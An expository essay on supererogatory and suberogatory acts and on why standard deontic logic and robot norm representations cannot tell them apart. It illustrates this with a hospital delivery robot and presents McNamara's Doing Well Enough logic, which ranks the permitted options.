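# Supererogation and Suberogation in the Norm Representations of Robots and Other Agents

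## Acts that are good but not required, and acts that are permitted but bad

Supererogation means going beyond the call of duty. A supererogatory act is permitted and praiseworthy but not required. Philosophers who accept such acts often also accept a rough opposite, the suberogatory act, which is permitted but bad and blameworthy. Both categories come from ethics, and both pose a problem for deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission. The problem also arises in robotics, because engineers who want a machine to respect human norms usually have it store them as things it must, may or must not do. Acts that are good but not required then fall into the same category as acts that are permitted but bad, along with morally neutral acts.

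McNamara's *Supererogation, Inside and Out* gives a clear example of an act that is good but not required. A toddler is trapped in a burning building, and the fire engines are still far away. Attempting a rescue would be seriously risky even for an experienced crew. A passing mailwoman considers all this, goes in, reaches the toddler and waits on an upper floor until the crew arrives and she can drop the child down to them. Nobody could fairly have accused her of neglecting a duty if she had stayed outside, but going in was much better, and she deserves praise for it.

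Examples of acts that are permitted but bad tend to be more minor. In *Defending the Suberogatory*, Atkins and Nance (2015) retell one from the philosopher Julia Driver. A train passenger takes the window seat he wants and refuses to swap, which keeps a happy couple from sitting together. He is within his rights, but his behaviour is worse than neutral. In another of Driver's cases, a friend who once helped you move flat is now moving herself, and you refuse to help even though you have no other plans. It seems too strong to say you had an obligation to help, but refusing looks bad.

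McNamara sets out what he calls the standard analysis of both ideas. An act is supererogatory for someone when it is optional (neither required nor forbidden), she would be praiseworthy for doing it, and she would not be blameworthy for leaving it undone. A suberogatory act is also optional, but she would be blameworthy for doing it and would not be praiseworthy for refraining. Read strictly, that last condition excludes the train seat case, because Driver counts giving up the seat as supererogatory, and so praiseworthy. The philosopher Gregory Mellema calls such cases "quasi-suberogation". The distinction matters little here, because the looser definition, permitted yet bad and blameworthy to do, covers both the seat and the favour, and Driver requires only that suberogatory acts be "bad to do, but not forbidden".

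### Three judgements about one act

These definitions mix three kinds of judgement, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion. The deontic status of an act is whether it is required, permitted, forbidden or optional. The value of its outcome is how good or bad the world is as a result. Aretaic appraisal (from the Greek for virtue) is a judgement of whether the act reflects well on the agent, badly, or neither.

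Two of McNamara's cases show that doing more good than is required does not by itself make someone praiseworthy. In one, a man rescues an infant from a burning building only to get the plans to blow up a school bus that he believes are hidden in its nappy. He does more good than any passer-by had to do, but he deserves no praise. In the other, perhaps more telling case, a Pharisee who makes a policy of doing the bare minimum for others has promised a man 14 pounds of wheat, but misremembers the figure and hands over 15. He has accidentally done more good than he was morally required to do, and he would want the extra pound back if he found out. By the standard analysis, neither man performed a supererogatory act.

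A person can also deserve praise without going beyond duty. Atkins and Nance cite Driver's example of a soldier who refuses, under torture, to reveal where his comrades are. He has a duty to stay silent, but he deserves more praise than most people who do small favours.

McNamara concludes that an observer can usually tell that someone would be doing more than she has to without knowing anything about her motives, but needs some confidence about her state of mind to call the act supererogatory. This is one reason the definition through praise is not the only one in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) objects that supererogation applies primarily to acts, whereas praise goes to people, and reports that some philosophers see no necessary connection between the two. Unlike wider definitions such as "good to do but not wrong not to do", which include every small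 courtesy, the narrower definition through praise captures what made the rescue remarkable.

An optional act is not always an indifferent one, though writers have often treated the two words as equivalent. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa's 1966 test counts an act as indifferent when doing it and not doing it are both morally neutral. The mailwoman's rescue was optional but far from indifferent, while her choice of which hand to open the door with was both optional and indifferent.

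### Where the categories come from

The term "supererogation" comes from theology. The Latin *supererogare* means to pay out more than is due, and it first appears in the Latin New Testament, in the parable of the Good Samaritan. The Roman Catholic doctrine of supererogation separates precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which address the few who seek perfection. Its model is Jesus telling a man who wants eternal life to keep the commandments and, if he wants to be perfect, to sell what he has and give to the poor. According to the doctrine, the saints had earned more merit than their own salvation needed, and the Church could use the surplus to remit the sins of others. The trade in indulgences rested on that idea. Luther and Calvin attacked the theory along with the trade, arguing that no human being can do even all that duty demands, let alone more. Interest in the concept then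 declined sharply, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modern, non-religious discussion began only in 1958.

The best-known example in J. O. Urmson's "Saints and Heroes" (1958) is a squad of soldiers practising with live grenades. One grenade slips and rolls close to the group, and a soldier throws himself on it and dies, shielding the rest. Urmson asked, "Could a superior have decently ordered him to do it?" and answered that plainly none could. Archer, in *The Supererogatory and How Not to Accommodate It*, finds two arguments in Urmson's discussion that the soldier had no duty to do this. The first is that if an act is a duty, others may legitimately demand it, and nobody could legitimately demand this. The second is that anyone who fails in a duty without an excuse is blameworthy, and a soldier who held back would not be, even without an excuse. Both arguments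 depend on a supposed link between the concept of duty and what people may demand or blame. Archer cites John Stuart Mill and Stephen Darwall in support of such links, but Dale Dorsey, the philosopher Archer is answering, rejects them.

Urmson complained that moral theory had no place for the soldier who falls on a grenade. Pybus (1982), in *'Saints and Heroes'*, states the complaint fairly, though she denies that any act is supererogatory. On her account of it, traditional theories sort acts into duties, permissible acts and wrongs. The soldier's act is neither a duty nor a wrong, and "permissible" is an inadequate description because he deserves moral praise. Urmson's own wording was slightly different, attacking "the trichotomy of duties, indifferent actions, and wrongdoing". Chopra (1963) quotes this phrase in *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'*, then suggests that Urmson made the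 division look more implausible than it need be.

Chopra has a point that matters for machines. If the middle box holds indifferent acts, the soldier's act fits nowhere and the scheme is false. If it holds permitted acts, the soldier's act fits, but the label leaves out what people would most want to know about it. A robot with the labels required, permitted and forbidden has this second, milder defect. It will correctly label a heroic act as permitted, but it will give the same label to scratching one's nose.

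Chisholm's "Supererogation and Offence" (1963) gave a fuller scheme, which judges doing an act separately from not doing it. A required act is good to do and bad not to do, and a forbidden act is the reverse. The acts of Urmson's saints and heroes are good to do but not bad not to do. By symmetry, there could also be acts that are bad to do but not good not to do. Chisholm called these offences, a term kept in older texts, but the category is now usually called suberogation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is taking too long over a restaurant table while others wait. The encyclopedia regards the category as an artificial invention, and philosophers still dispute whether any act belongs in it.

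Driver introduced the name "suberogatory" in a 1992 article with that title, but acknowledged that the idea has roots in Islamic philosophy. The article added to Chisholm's scheme a set of cases that, Driver argued, the category explains best. In a later lecture, *Blame and the Suberogatory*, Driver describes people who insist on their rights when the balance of moral reasons suggests they should not, and uses these cases to argue against the assumption that only wrong acts deserve blame. Urmson's argument from blame can still hold, because it needs unexcused failures of duty to be blameworthy, which allows some other acts to be blameworthy too.

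### A robot at the lift

Medical robots already deliver medicines and lab samples, as Olson (2025) notes in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a thesis on giving artificial agents social and moral competence. Suppose one such robot must deliver a patient's medicine by ten o'clock, and on the way it reaches a lift where a nurse and a patient are waiting. It can push in ahead of them and deliver on time (R, for rude). It can wait its turn and deliver on time (N, for normal). It can wait, carry the nurse's load and still deliver on time, but lose its charging slot (H, for helpful). Or it can fail to deliver by ten (F). In each case, its status light may or may not blink. Assume no hospital rule forbids pushing in at the lift or obliges robots to carry things for staff.

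The last column below shows any praise or blame a human porter would deserve for doing the same thing for ordinary reasons and without an excuse, since whether a robot can deserve either is a separate question.

| Act | Deontic status | Outcome | Appraisal of a porter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: deliver, pushing ahead | optional | medicine on time; nurse and patient held up | blameworthy |
| N: deliver normally | optional | medicine on time | neutral |
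| H: deliver and carry the load | optional | medicine on time; nurse relieved; charging slot lost | praiseworthy |
| F: fail to deliver | forbidden | medicine late or missing | blameworthy |
| Light blinks | optional (and indifferent) | no difference | neutral |

The requirement is delivery by ten, and R, N and H are three ways of meeting it. The example includes the charging slot because many philosophers think a supererogatory act must involve some sacrifice by its agent.

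A norm representation is the data structure or formula in which an artificial agent stores what it must, may or must not do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. The paper's preferred formula for storing a norm is 𝔻(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context, and the operator 𝔻 marks the pair as prescribed, permitted or prohibited. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn from rewards, still uses the same three categories, with the operators O, P and F for obligation, permission and prohibition.

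Malle and colleagues also describe what each type should do inside a planner. Prescriptions generate goals. Prohibitions stop the pursuit of a goal when it involves a prohibited action or consequence. Permissions affirm goals the system already has. At the lift, the prescription to deliver by ten sets the goal and rules out F. R, N and H all reach the goal and break no prohibition, so the robot must choose among them by some other criterion, probably travel time or battery charge. If it is travel time, the robot pushes in ahead of the nurse and patient whenever that is quicker. The robot is still following its norms, which do not distinguish the rude delivery from the helpful one.

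Malle and colleagues do allow for finer grades. They let 𝔻 take any value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), and Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently distinguished grades of prohibition, including "frowned upon". But the scale measures how strongly a community demands something, so moving R down to 0.4 and H up to 0.6 would misrepresent both acts. Carrying the load would become a weak duty, though nobody demands it, and pushing in would be mildly prohibited when by assumption it is allowed. Urmson's soldier shows how far demand and praise can differ, since few acts earn more praise than his even though no one may demand it.

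The same gap limits the robot's explanations. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, hold that artificial agents in human settings will need norms both to choose their behaviour and to justify it in ordinary language. If the nurse asks why the robot pushed in, it can answer from its norms only that the delivery was required and that pushing in was not forbidden. This is true, but it leaves out that pushing in was inconsiderate. If the nurse asks why the robot gave up its charging slot to carry the load, its answer has the same form and leaves out that the load was worth carrying.

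A robot that can label acts only as required, permitted or forbidden also could not judge other people's conduct as bystanders do. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, Malle (2020) defines moral judgements as evaluations that people make in response to the violation of a moral norm. A robot built on that definition would find no violation when one porter shoves past a patient at the lift or when another stops to take the nurse's bags. It would label both acts "permitted", while the patient would think worse of the first porter and better of the second.

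## Why standard deontic logic has no place for either category

The labels required, permitted and forbidden also belong to deontic logic, whose best-known system is standard deontic logic (SDL). SDL, which grew out of a system Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951, treats obligation as a kind of necessity and permission as a kind of possibility. The analogy is much older. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, find it in fourteenth-century philosophers and in Leibniz, who defined the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do and the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do.

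A good person would probably never push in ahead of a patient at a lift, so Leibniz's definition makes pushing in forbidden, and not just bad. If a good person would always help with the load, the definition makes helping a duty. SDL does not have to draw either conclusion, but it cannot distinguish the two acts. Some philosophers go further and argue that deontic logic rules out supererogation altogether. Whether it does depends on how one reads "obligatory".

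### One operator and three positions

SDL adds a single symbol, OB, to ordinary propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if"). If d stands for "the medicine arrives by ten", then OB d means that it is obligatory that the medicine arrives by ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the following axioms and rules, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then":

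- Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
- OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q). For example, if it is obligatory that the robot logs the delivery if it makes one, and the delivery is obligatory, then logging it is obligatory too.
- OB p → ¬OB ¬p. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
- From p and p → q, infer q.
- If p is a theorem, then so is OB p.

The last rule has the odd result that the robot's status light is always obligated either to blink or not to blink. Logicians keep the rule mainly because it places SDL in a well-studied family of modal logics. The ban on conflicting obligations is a more serious commitment, because it rules out genuine moral dilemmas.

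To say when these formulas are true, logicians consider all the ways things could go, which they call possible worlds. From the standpoint of any one world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory holds in them. SDL assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world. This is what makes the ban on conflicts true, since a world in which both p and ¬p held would be impossible. The other operators come from OB by definition:

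| Formula | Meaning | Definition | True when, among the acceptable worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB p | p is obligatory | (basic) | p holds in all |
| PE p | p is permitted | ¬OB ¬p | p holds in at least one |
| IM p | p is forbidden | OB ¬p | p holds in none |
| OP p | p is optional | ¬OB p and ¬OB ¬p | p holds in some but not all |

Every statement holds in all the acceptable worlds, in none of them, or in only some. Each is therefore obligatory, forbidden or optional, and only one of these. McNamara's *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and DWE* thus counts three positions that a person can take towards a statement in SDL. A permitted statement is either obligatory or optional, so permission is not a fourth position.

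### Swapping the rude act for the helpful one

In the hospital example, the robot can deliver rudely (R), normally (N) or helpfully (H), or fail to deliver (F), each with or without the blinking light, which makes eight worlds. The six in which the medicine arrives by ten are acceptable, and we can suppose that exactly these six are acceptable from the standpoint of every world. Let r stand for "the robot pushes ahead", h for "the robot carries the load" and b for "the light blinks". In the two F worlds, r and h are both false.

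Delivery is obligatory because d holds in all six acceptable worlds. Pushing ahead occurs in two of the six, carrying the load in two, and blinking in three, so each is optional.

No SDL formula built from these letters, however long, can separate the helpful act from the rude one. To prove this, take any such formula and swap r and h wherever they occur. Then pair each R world with the H world that has the same light, and each N or F world with itself. Now r is true in a world exactly when h is true in its partner, while d and b have the same value in both. So any formula without OB is true in a world exactly when its swapped version is true in the partner. The partners of the six acceptable worlds are those same six worlds, so a formula holds in all of them exactly when its swapped version does. The result therefore still holds when OB is added, and repeating this step covers formulas with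 one OB inside another.

Suppose a logician proposes an SDL formula as the definition of "supererogatory". Before the robot has done either thing, the formula is true of carrying the load if and only if it is true of pushing ahead. The same goes for any proposed definition of "suberogatory". Once the robot has acted, a formula can record that it carried the load, but this describes only what happened, not the act's moral status.

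The light differs slightly because it can blink while the robot carries the load, whereas the robot cannot carry the load and push ahead at the same time. SDL formulas can express this difference, but it concerns only which facts can occur together. Individually, pushing ahead, carrying the load and blinking all have the same status in SDL.

Giving the robot a larger vocabulary does not solve the problem. Let s stand for "the robot loses its charging slot". Then OB(h → s) is true and OB(r → s) is false, so h and r are no longer symmetric. But losing the slot is just another optional event, and nothing in SDL makes it count for or against an act. Adding a letter intended to mean "something good happens" would not help either, since the same axioms apply to every letter.

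The gap also affects ordinary advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sensible example "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend". At the lift, the equivalent is "the robot may leave the load, but it ought to carry it". If OB means "ought", this becomes PE ¬h and OB h. By definition PE ¬h is equivalent to ¬OB h, so the two formulas contradict each other. If OB means "must", the contradiction disappears, but SDL cannot express "ought". It also cannot express "the least you can do", which picks out the lowest of the permitted options.

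### If only the best is acceptable

The argument so far shows only that SDL lacks the vocabulary for supererogation and suberogation. A much stronger result follows if "obligatory" means "true in all the best worlds". Logicians often define it this way: they rank worlds from better to worse, assume there is always at least one best world, and count only the best as acceptable.

If worlds are ranked with H above N, N above R and R above F, regardless of the light, the best worlds are the two in which the robot carries the load. Carrying the load is then obligatory, and both pushing ahead and delivering normally are forbidden, so a robot that waits its turn and brings the medicine on time has broken a rule.

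The argument applies beyond the hospital example. A permitted act occurs in at least one best world, and if it is optional, there is also a best world in which it does not occur. Those two worlds are equally good, so an optional act cannot make things better than they could permissibly have been without it. The mailwoman's act in McNamara's example did make things better in this way, so on this reading she was obligated to go into the burning building. Standard deontic logic also rules out permitted but bad acts, because an act that always makes things worse than they could have been occurs in no best world and is therefore forbidden. Someone might still deserve praise for choosing the more demanding of two equally good options, but that was not the mailwoman's situation.

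None of this follows from SDL's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the best-worlds semantics yields the same theorems as the plain version. The two differ in which worlds one calls acceptable. Someone who calls all six on-time worlds acceptable can use every axiom of SDL and still treat carrying the load as optional.

Readers can easily mistake the weaker reading for the stronger one, partly because logicians often call acceptable worlds "ideal". *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) uses the word for a world in which all the norms hold. But a world can also be ideal because people in it do more than the norms require. In the model, all six on-time worlds are ideal in the first sense, but only the two H worlds are in the second.

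Efforts to fix a different fault in SDL made the stronger reading more common. In 1963 Chisholm described a man, Jones, who ought to go to help his neighbours and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go. These four statements are consistent, and none follows from the others. Yet in SDL they are either contradictory or redundant. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed an early repair that added conditional obligations, where q is obligatory given p when q holds in all the best worlds in which p holds. Other repairs and rival systems followed, and a later chapter, also titled *Deontic Logic*, describes the "standard" in SDL's name as a misnomer.

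Hansson's repair can distinguish the rude act from the helpful one at the lift. Among the worlds where the robot doesn't carry the load, the best are those in which it delivers normally, so given that it doesn't carry the load, it must not push ahead. Among the worlds where it doesn't push ahead, however, the best are those in which it carries the load, so it has no obligation to leave the load alone. But an unconditional obligation in this system is whatever holds in the best worlds overall, so carrying the load is still a duty.

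The same conclusion follows from some moral theories that make no use of worlds. Hilpinen and McNamara describe a simple form of act-utilitarianism on which an act is obligatory whenever doing it is better than not doing it. This leaves no room for optional good deeds, which they say many philosophers count as a weakness of the theory. Lennart Åqvist built the same idea into a logic in 1963 by defining "p is obligatory" as "p is better than not-p". Such definitions reflect a real philosophical puzzle. Horgan and Timmons (2010) report the complaint that supererogation is paradoxical, since supererogatory acts are supposed to be good, and even best, so it is hard to see why they are not required. A designer who adopts the best-worlds reading has settled that dispute against supererogation, perhaps without noticing. The same can happen with learning agents whose obligations are defined by optimal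 actions.

### Optional does not mean indifferent

Philosophers who accept supererogation have often objected that deontic logic's threefold scheme excludes supererogation from the start. In *Doing Well Enough*, McNamara sums up their objection as "The threefold scheme must go!" and replies that they have confused two schemes that look almost identical.

One is the scheme that SDL contains, on which everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional. These three categories cover everything by definition, since "optional" just means "neither obligatory nor forbidden". Nothing falls under two of them, because SDL rules out conflicting obligations. People can object to that ban, or object that real rulebooks have gaps where nobody has decided anything, but neither objection has much to do with supererogation.

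The other scheme replaces "optional" with "indifferent", so that everything is obligatory, forbidden or morally indifferent. This is a substantive claim because it implies that whatever is optional is also indifferent. Everything that matters morally would then be either required or prohibited, which McNamara describes as morality ruling with an "iron fist". Anyone who accepts this scheme has to deny that the mailwoman's rescue was both optional and morally significant.

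The two schemes match Chopra's two readings of Urmson's middle category, and confusion between them was common on both sides. According to McNamara, the confusion goes back to von Wright's first paper on the subject and appears even in the opening paragraph of Urmson's "Saints and Heroes", though Urmson's intention there is clear. The notation helped to spread it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* observes that logicians who label the optional at all tend to use the letter I, for "indifference". McNamara's usage has since gained ground, even among opponents of supererogation. *Must We Be Perfect?* (2021), which argues against supererogation, quotes a definition of "optional" by Claire Benn that follows McNamara's, so its attack on the category does not rely on the confusion.

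The hospital model supports McNamara's reply because it satisfies every axiom of SDL and treats carrying the load as optional. The charge that SDL rules out good acts that nobody has to do is therefore false, unless one also adopts the best-worlds reading. But the model shows only that SDL is consistent with such acts. McNamara concedes that the early logicians failed insofar as they were trying to represent indifference; their "I" applied to both rescues and blinking lights.

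McNamara shows that it is not enough to add a symbol for "indifferent" and define the supererogatory as whatever is optional but not indifferent. If an act is optional, so is leaving it undone, and if it matters whether someone does it, it matters equally whether they don't. The definition therefore implies that whenever carrying the load is supererogatory, leaving it on the floor is supererogatory too. It would also count pushing ahead as supererogatory, since that is optional and matters morally. An adequate logic must represent which of two permitted options is better, and McNamara's own system, Doing Well Enough (DWE), does so by ranking the acceptable worlds.

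The logicians' omission was also avoidable. In 1894, more than half a century before Urmson's article, the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong sorted acts into four classes: meritorious, correct, excusable and reprehensible. According to Hilpinen and McNamara, the "correct" acts seem to be the obligatory ones, while the "excusable" ones are permitted but have negative value. Meinong's scheme thus had places for both the helpful delivery and the rude one. It had no place for indifferent acts such as the blinking light, so Hilpinen and McNamara had to add a class for them when they set out the scheme.

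### Two early codes for hospital robots

Roboticists inherited the threefold scheme. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". Robots should also perform every action that is obligatory for them, except where obligations tie or conflict. Human overseers would choose an ethical code and translate it into logic, and the robot would need a proof before it acted. The approach is appealing because a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, so it gives more reason to trust a robot than a record of good behavior in tests.

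Their worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then well in the future. One robot could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. Another could delay a patient's expensive pain medication to save the hospital money. The example compares four candidate codes and grades the possible outcomes from (−!!), in which both robots do the wrong thing, up to (+!!), in which neither does. A proof system then checks which code guarantees (+!!), and only the code that prohibits both wrongs passes. The paper presents SDL as background, but the example uses a richer logic, based on John Horty's work, that can express what a particular agent ought to bring about. Even so, the codes are meant to sort every action into what Bringsjord and colleagues call the "trio" of permissible, obligatory and forbidden.

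Those three categories are probably enough to stop a robot from killing a patient. Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately left aside scenarios in which all the available actions are innocuous, because their aim was to protect people from dangerous machines. But a delivery robot spends much of its day making innocuous choices, and the method gives poor guidance on them. If the code lists both pushing ahead at the lift and carrying a nurse's load as permitted, the robot can prove that each is permissible but has no moral ground for choosing between them. Suppose instead that the code requires delivery by ten but mentions neither act. A duty to deliver implies nothing about either act, so the robot can't prove that either is permissible and must refrain from helping the nurse as well as from pushing ahead.

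A designer could get the desired behaviour by forbidding the robot to push ahead and requiring it to carry loads, but this would misstate the hospital's norms, just as moving the two acts along Malle's scale would. The robot would then misinform anyone who asked it what porters have to do.

After the 2006 system, Bringsjord's group developed a more expressive language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. The group used related calculi to model reasoning about other people's false beliefs and cases of acting against one's own principles. The 2006 paper is best read as an early statement of a research programme, and its trio as a starting point.

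In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) rewrote the same intensive care example in SDL itself. They relied on an earlier claim that Horty's logic, in the form Bringsjord's group had used, is not essentially different from SDL. Their method translates SDL formulas into a description logic (a language for classifying things and their relations) that existing theorem provers can handle. To check whether a code guarantees the best outcome, (+!!), they gave the prover Hyper the assumptions that the code is in force and that some acceptable world lacks (+!!). If these assumptions are contradictory, the code guarantees (+!!). Hyper found the contradiction for the strictest code in about 2.6 seconds, and the other three codes failed the test.

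This usefully demonstrated that ordinary theorem provers can check a robot's rules, but it did not give SDL a way to rank degrees of goodness. Furbach and colleagues remark that terms like (+!!) are just atomic formulas, with the same logical standing as "the light blinks". Four rules state which combination of acts leads to which grade, but no rule puts one grade above another, so the ranking comes only from the people who read the symbols. Hyper would find the same contradiction if "the corridor is blue" replaced (+!!) throughout.

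## Ranking the permitted options from the minimum to the maximum

McNamara's Doing Well Enough (DWE) logic divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, as SDL does, but it also ranks the acceptable worlds from worst to best. Obligation still depends only on which worlds are acceptable. This ranking lets DWE express the least that someone may do, the best she can do, and the range in between.

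McNamara developed DWE in the late 1980s and 1990s, and sets it out again in a survey of the field for the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021). The survey reworks Chisholm's proposals from the 1960s and 1970s and covers later systems by Ulla Wessels, Lennart Åqvist and Sven Ove Hansson. McNamara finds the field underdeveloped. Much of the early work offered definitions or axioms with no formal semantics, and only a small body of work since the late 1980s meets the usual standards of deontic logic. He describes DWE as the first framework with a formal semantics designed for supererogation and related ideas.

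### Doing the minimum

For McNamara, a person goes beyond the call of duty when she does better than she would have done by meeting all her obligations in the least good way. Literally doing more than is required isn't enough, because, as he points out, nearly everyone does that all the time. Suppose you have promised to contact someone, and can do it by writing or by visiting. You have to make contact, but you don't have to write, so writing a letter already adds something that wasn't required. If any such addition went beyond duty, every kept promise would too.

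His standard example is about delivering delicate news. You have to tell a colleague something troubling, and you can do it by email, by phone or in person. You may use only one of these, all three are permissible, and the more personal the method, the better. McNamara sorts the options as follows:

- Giving the news is obligatory, because you do it whichever method you choose.
- The least you can do is send an email.
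- The best you can do is go in person.
- Phoning and going in person are both beyond the call, because they are permissible and doing the minimum excludes them.
- Emailing and phoning are both permissibly suboptimal, because they are permissible and doing the maximum excludes them.
- It is indifferent whether you wear black trousers that day.

All three methods are optional, but none is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* explains that whichever one you pick, you either do only the minimum or exceed it, and that this matters morally.

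Phoning is both beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal. McNamara intends this overlap, and another of his cases shows why it can be reasonable. Two children, Tiny Tim and Tiny Tara, are trapped in different parts of a burning building, and a passer-by has no duty to go in for either. The minimum is to pull the fire alarm and wait to direct the firefighters. If she brings out only Tim, she does much more than the minimum, but going back for Tara would be better still.

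### The operators and axioms

DWE adds four basic operators to propositional logic (OB, MI, MA and IN) and defines the rest from them. "Permitted", "forbidden" and "optional" keep their SDL definitions.

| Formula | Meaning | Definition | True when, among the acceptable worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB p | p is obligatory | (basic) | p holds in all |
| MI p | the minimum involves p | (basic) | p holds in all the lowest-ranked |
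| MA p | the maximum involves p | (basic) | p holds in all the highest-ranked |
| IN p | p is indifferent | (basic) | at every rank, p holds in some and fails in others |
| BC p | p is beyond the call | PE p and MI ¬p | p holds in at least one, but in none of the lowest-ranked |
| PS p | p is permissibly suboptimal | PE p and MA ¬p | p holds in at least one, but in none of the highest-ranked |

A model of DWE has three parts: a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are acceptable from the standpoint of each world, and a ranking of those worlds. As in SDL, there is always at least one acceptable world. The ranking compares every pair of acceptable worlds, allows ties, and is transitive (if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third).

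The table slightly simplifies the conditions for MI and MA. The acceptable worlds might get worse without end, so that none is lowest. The official condition for MI p allows for this by requiring only that p hold in some acceptable world and in every acceptable world ranked no higher than that one. The condition for MA p is the same with the order reversed. When there are finitely many ranks, these conditions are equivalent to those in the table.

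DWE keeps SDL's tautologies and both of its rules. Its other axioms are:

- For each of OB, MI and MA: if the operator applies to p → q and to p, then it applies to q.
- OB p → (MI p and MA p). Whatever is obligatory is part of both the minimum and the maximum.
- (MI p or MA p) → PE p. Whatever the minimum or the maximum involves is permitted.
- IN p → IN ¬p. If it is indifferent whether the light blinks, it is indifferent whether it doesn't.
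- IN p → (¬MI p and ¬MA p). Neither the minimum nor the maximum involves anything indifferent.
- If OB(p → q), OB(q → r), IN p and IN r, then IN q.

The second and third of these together imply that something and its opposite can't both be obligatory, so OB obeys all the laws of SDL. MI and MA each obey these laws too.

The logician Ed Mares pointed out the need for the last axiom, which is less obvious than the others. If the robot's light blinks red, it blinks, and if it blinks, it is on. Suppose it is indifferent whether the light blinks red and indifferent whether it is on. Then every rank contains a world where the light blinks red, and therefore blinks, and a world where it is off, and therefore doesn't blink. So it must also be indifferent whether the light blinks. Mares and McNamara proved in 1997 that the theorems of DWE are exactly the formulas true in all its models.

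The basic operators are limited for robots because they describe how things must or may turn out for a person, not what the person does. In Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, McNamara defends this by arguing that other people can fulfil some of our obligations for us. If a friend pays your debt, you have met your obligation. If a porter takes the medicine from the robot and delivers it by ten, OB d is satisfied. One can add an operator BA, for "brings it about that", and write OB BA d to say that the robot itself must make the delivery.

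### Why obligation ignores the ranking

In DWE, OB p requires p to hold in all the acceptable worlds, however they rank. If p had to hold only in the highest-ranked ones, you would be obligated to give the colleague the news in person, and phoning and emailing would both be forbidden. This is the best-worlds reading again, on which no act could go beyond the call of duty. DWE instead uses a separate operator, MA, for what holds in all the best acceptable worlds.

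McNamara thinks that English makes the same distinction, with "must" for OB and "ought" for MA. If a passenger says "you ought to take this exit", the driver will assume that other exits would also do. If they wouldn't, the driver can fairly ask why the passenger didn't say "must". Employers use "must" on signs about hand washing because "ought" would be too weak. "You ought to, but you don't have to" makes sense, whereas "you must, but you ought not to" makes sense only in a special context. The pattern also appears outside morality. A card player might say that the next card ought to be a spade but need not be, though it must be a spade or a club.

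According to McNamara, most twentieth-century moral philosophers and deontic logicians treated the two words as equivalent. It is close to a truism that you ought to do the best you can, so equating the words made the best option a duty and left little room for supererogation.

These examples are good evidence that "must" is stronger than "ought". McNamara's claim that "ought" picks out the best of the permitted options fits small favours better than heroism. It implies that the mailwoman ought to have gone into the burning building if that was the best thing open to her, and few bystanders would say that. But the formal system doesn't depend on the English word, since MA can mean "the maximum involves".

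### The robot with ranks

In the hospital example, the two worlds where the robot fails to deliver (F) are unacceptable. We can give both rude worlds (R) rank 1, both normal worlds (N) rank 2, and both helpful worlds (H) rank 3.

Delivering by ten is obligatory, because it happens in all six acceptable worlds. Carrying the load is beyond the call, because it is permitted but doesn't happen at rank 1. Pushing ahead is permissibly suboptimal, because it is permitted but doesn't happen at rank 3. Whether the light blinks is indifferent, since every rank contains one world where it blinks and one where it doesn't.

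DWE can therefore separate the helpful act from the rude one. The proof that SDL cannot do so depended on swapping the R and H worlds, but in DWE that swap reverses the ranking. The robot can also represent advice that SDL couldn't express, that it may leave the load but ought to carry it. This becomes PE ¬h together with MA h, and the two are consistent. The robot doesn't have to represent help with the load as a demand, as it would on a single scale from prohibited to prescribed. The rank records how good a permitted delivery is and doesn't affect what the hospital requires.

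SDL has three positions that a person can take towards a statement, and DWE has twelve. The minimum can require the statement, rule it out or leave it open, and so can the maximum, which gives the nine combinations in the table below. Three of these split in two, depending on what happens at the ranks in the middle, making twelve in total.

| | Maximum requires it | Maximum leaves it open | Maximum rules it out |
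|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum requires it** | delivering by ten (obligatory); delivering, but not normally (optional) | not carrying the load with the light blinking | pushing ahead |
| **Minimum leaves it open** | not pushing ahead with the light blinking | the light blinking (indifferent); the light blinking without a normal delivery (not indifferent) | pushing ahead with the light blinking |
| **Minimum rules it out** | carrying the load | carrying the load with the light blinking | failing to deliver (forbidden); delivering normally (optional) |

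Ten of the twelve positions subdivide SDL's single category "optional". Even this small example has an instance of every one, though some are rather artificial. A hospital would have little use, for example, for a view on carrying loads with the light blinking.

### Ordinary delivery also counts as beyond the call

The bottom right cell of the table contains an awkward result. Delivering normally meets the definition of beyond the call because it is permitted but excluded from the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds, where the robot pushes ahead. It is also permissibly suboptimal, because the highest-ranked worlds exclude it too. This result follows from McNamara's definitions and the ranks assigned above, but he does not give this example himself.

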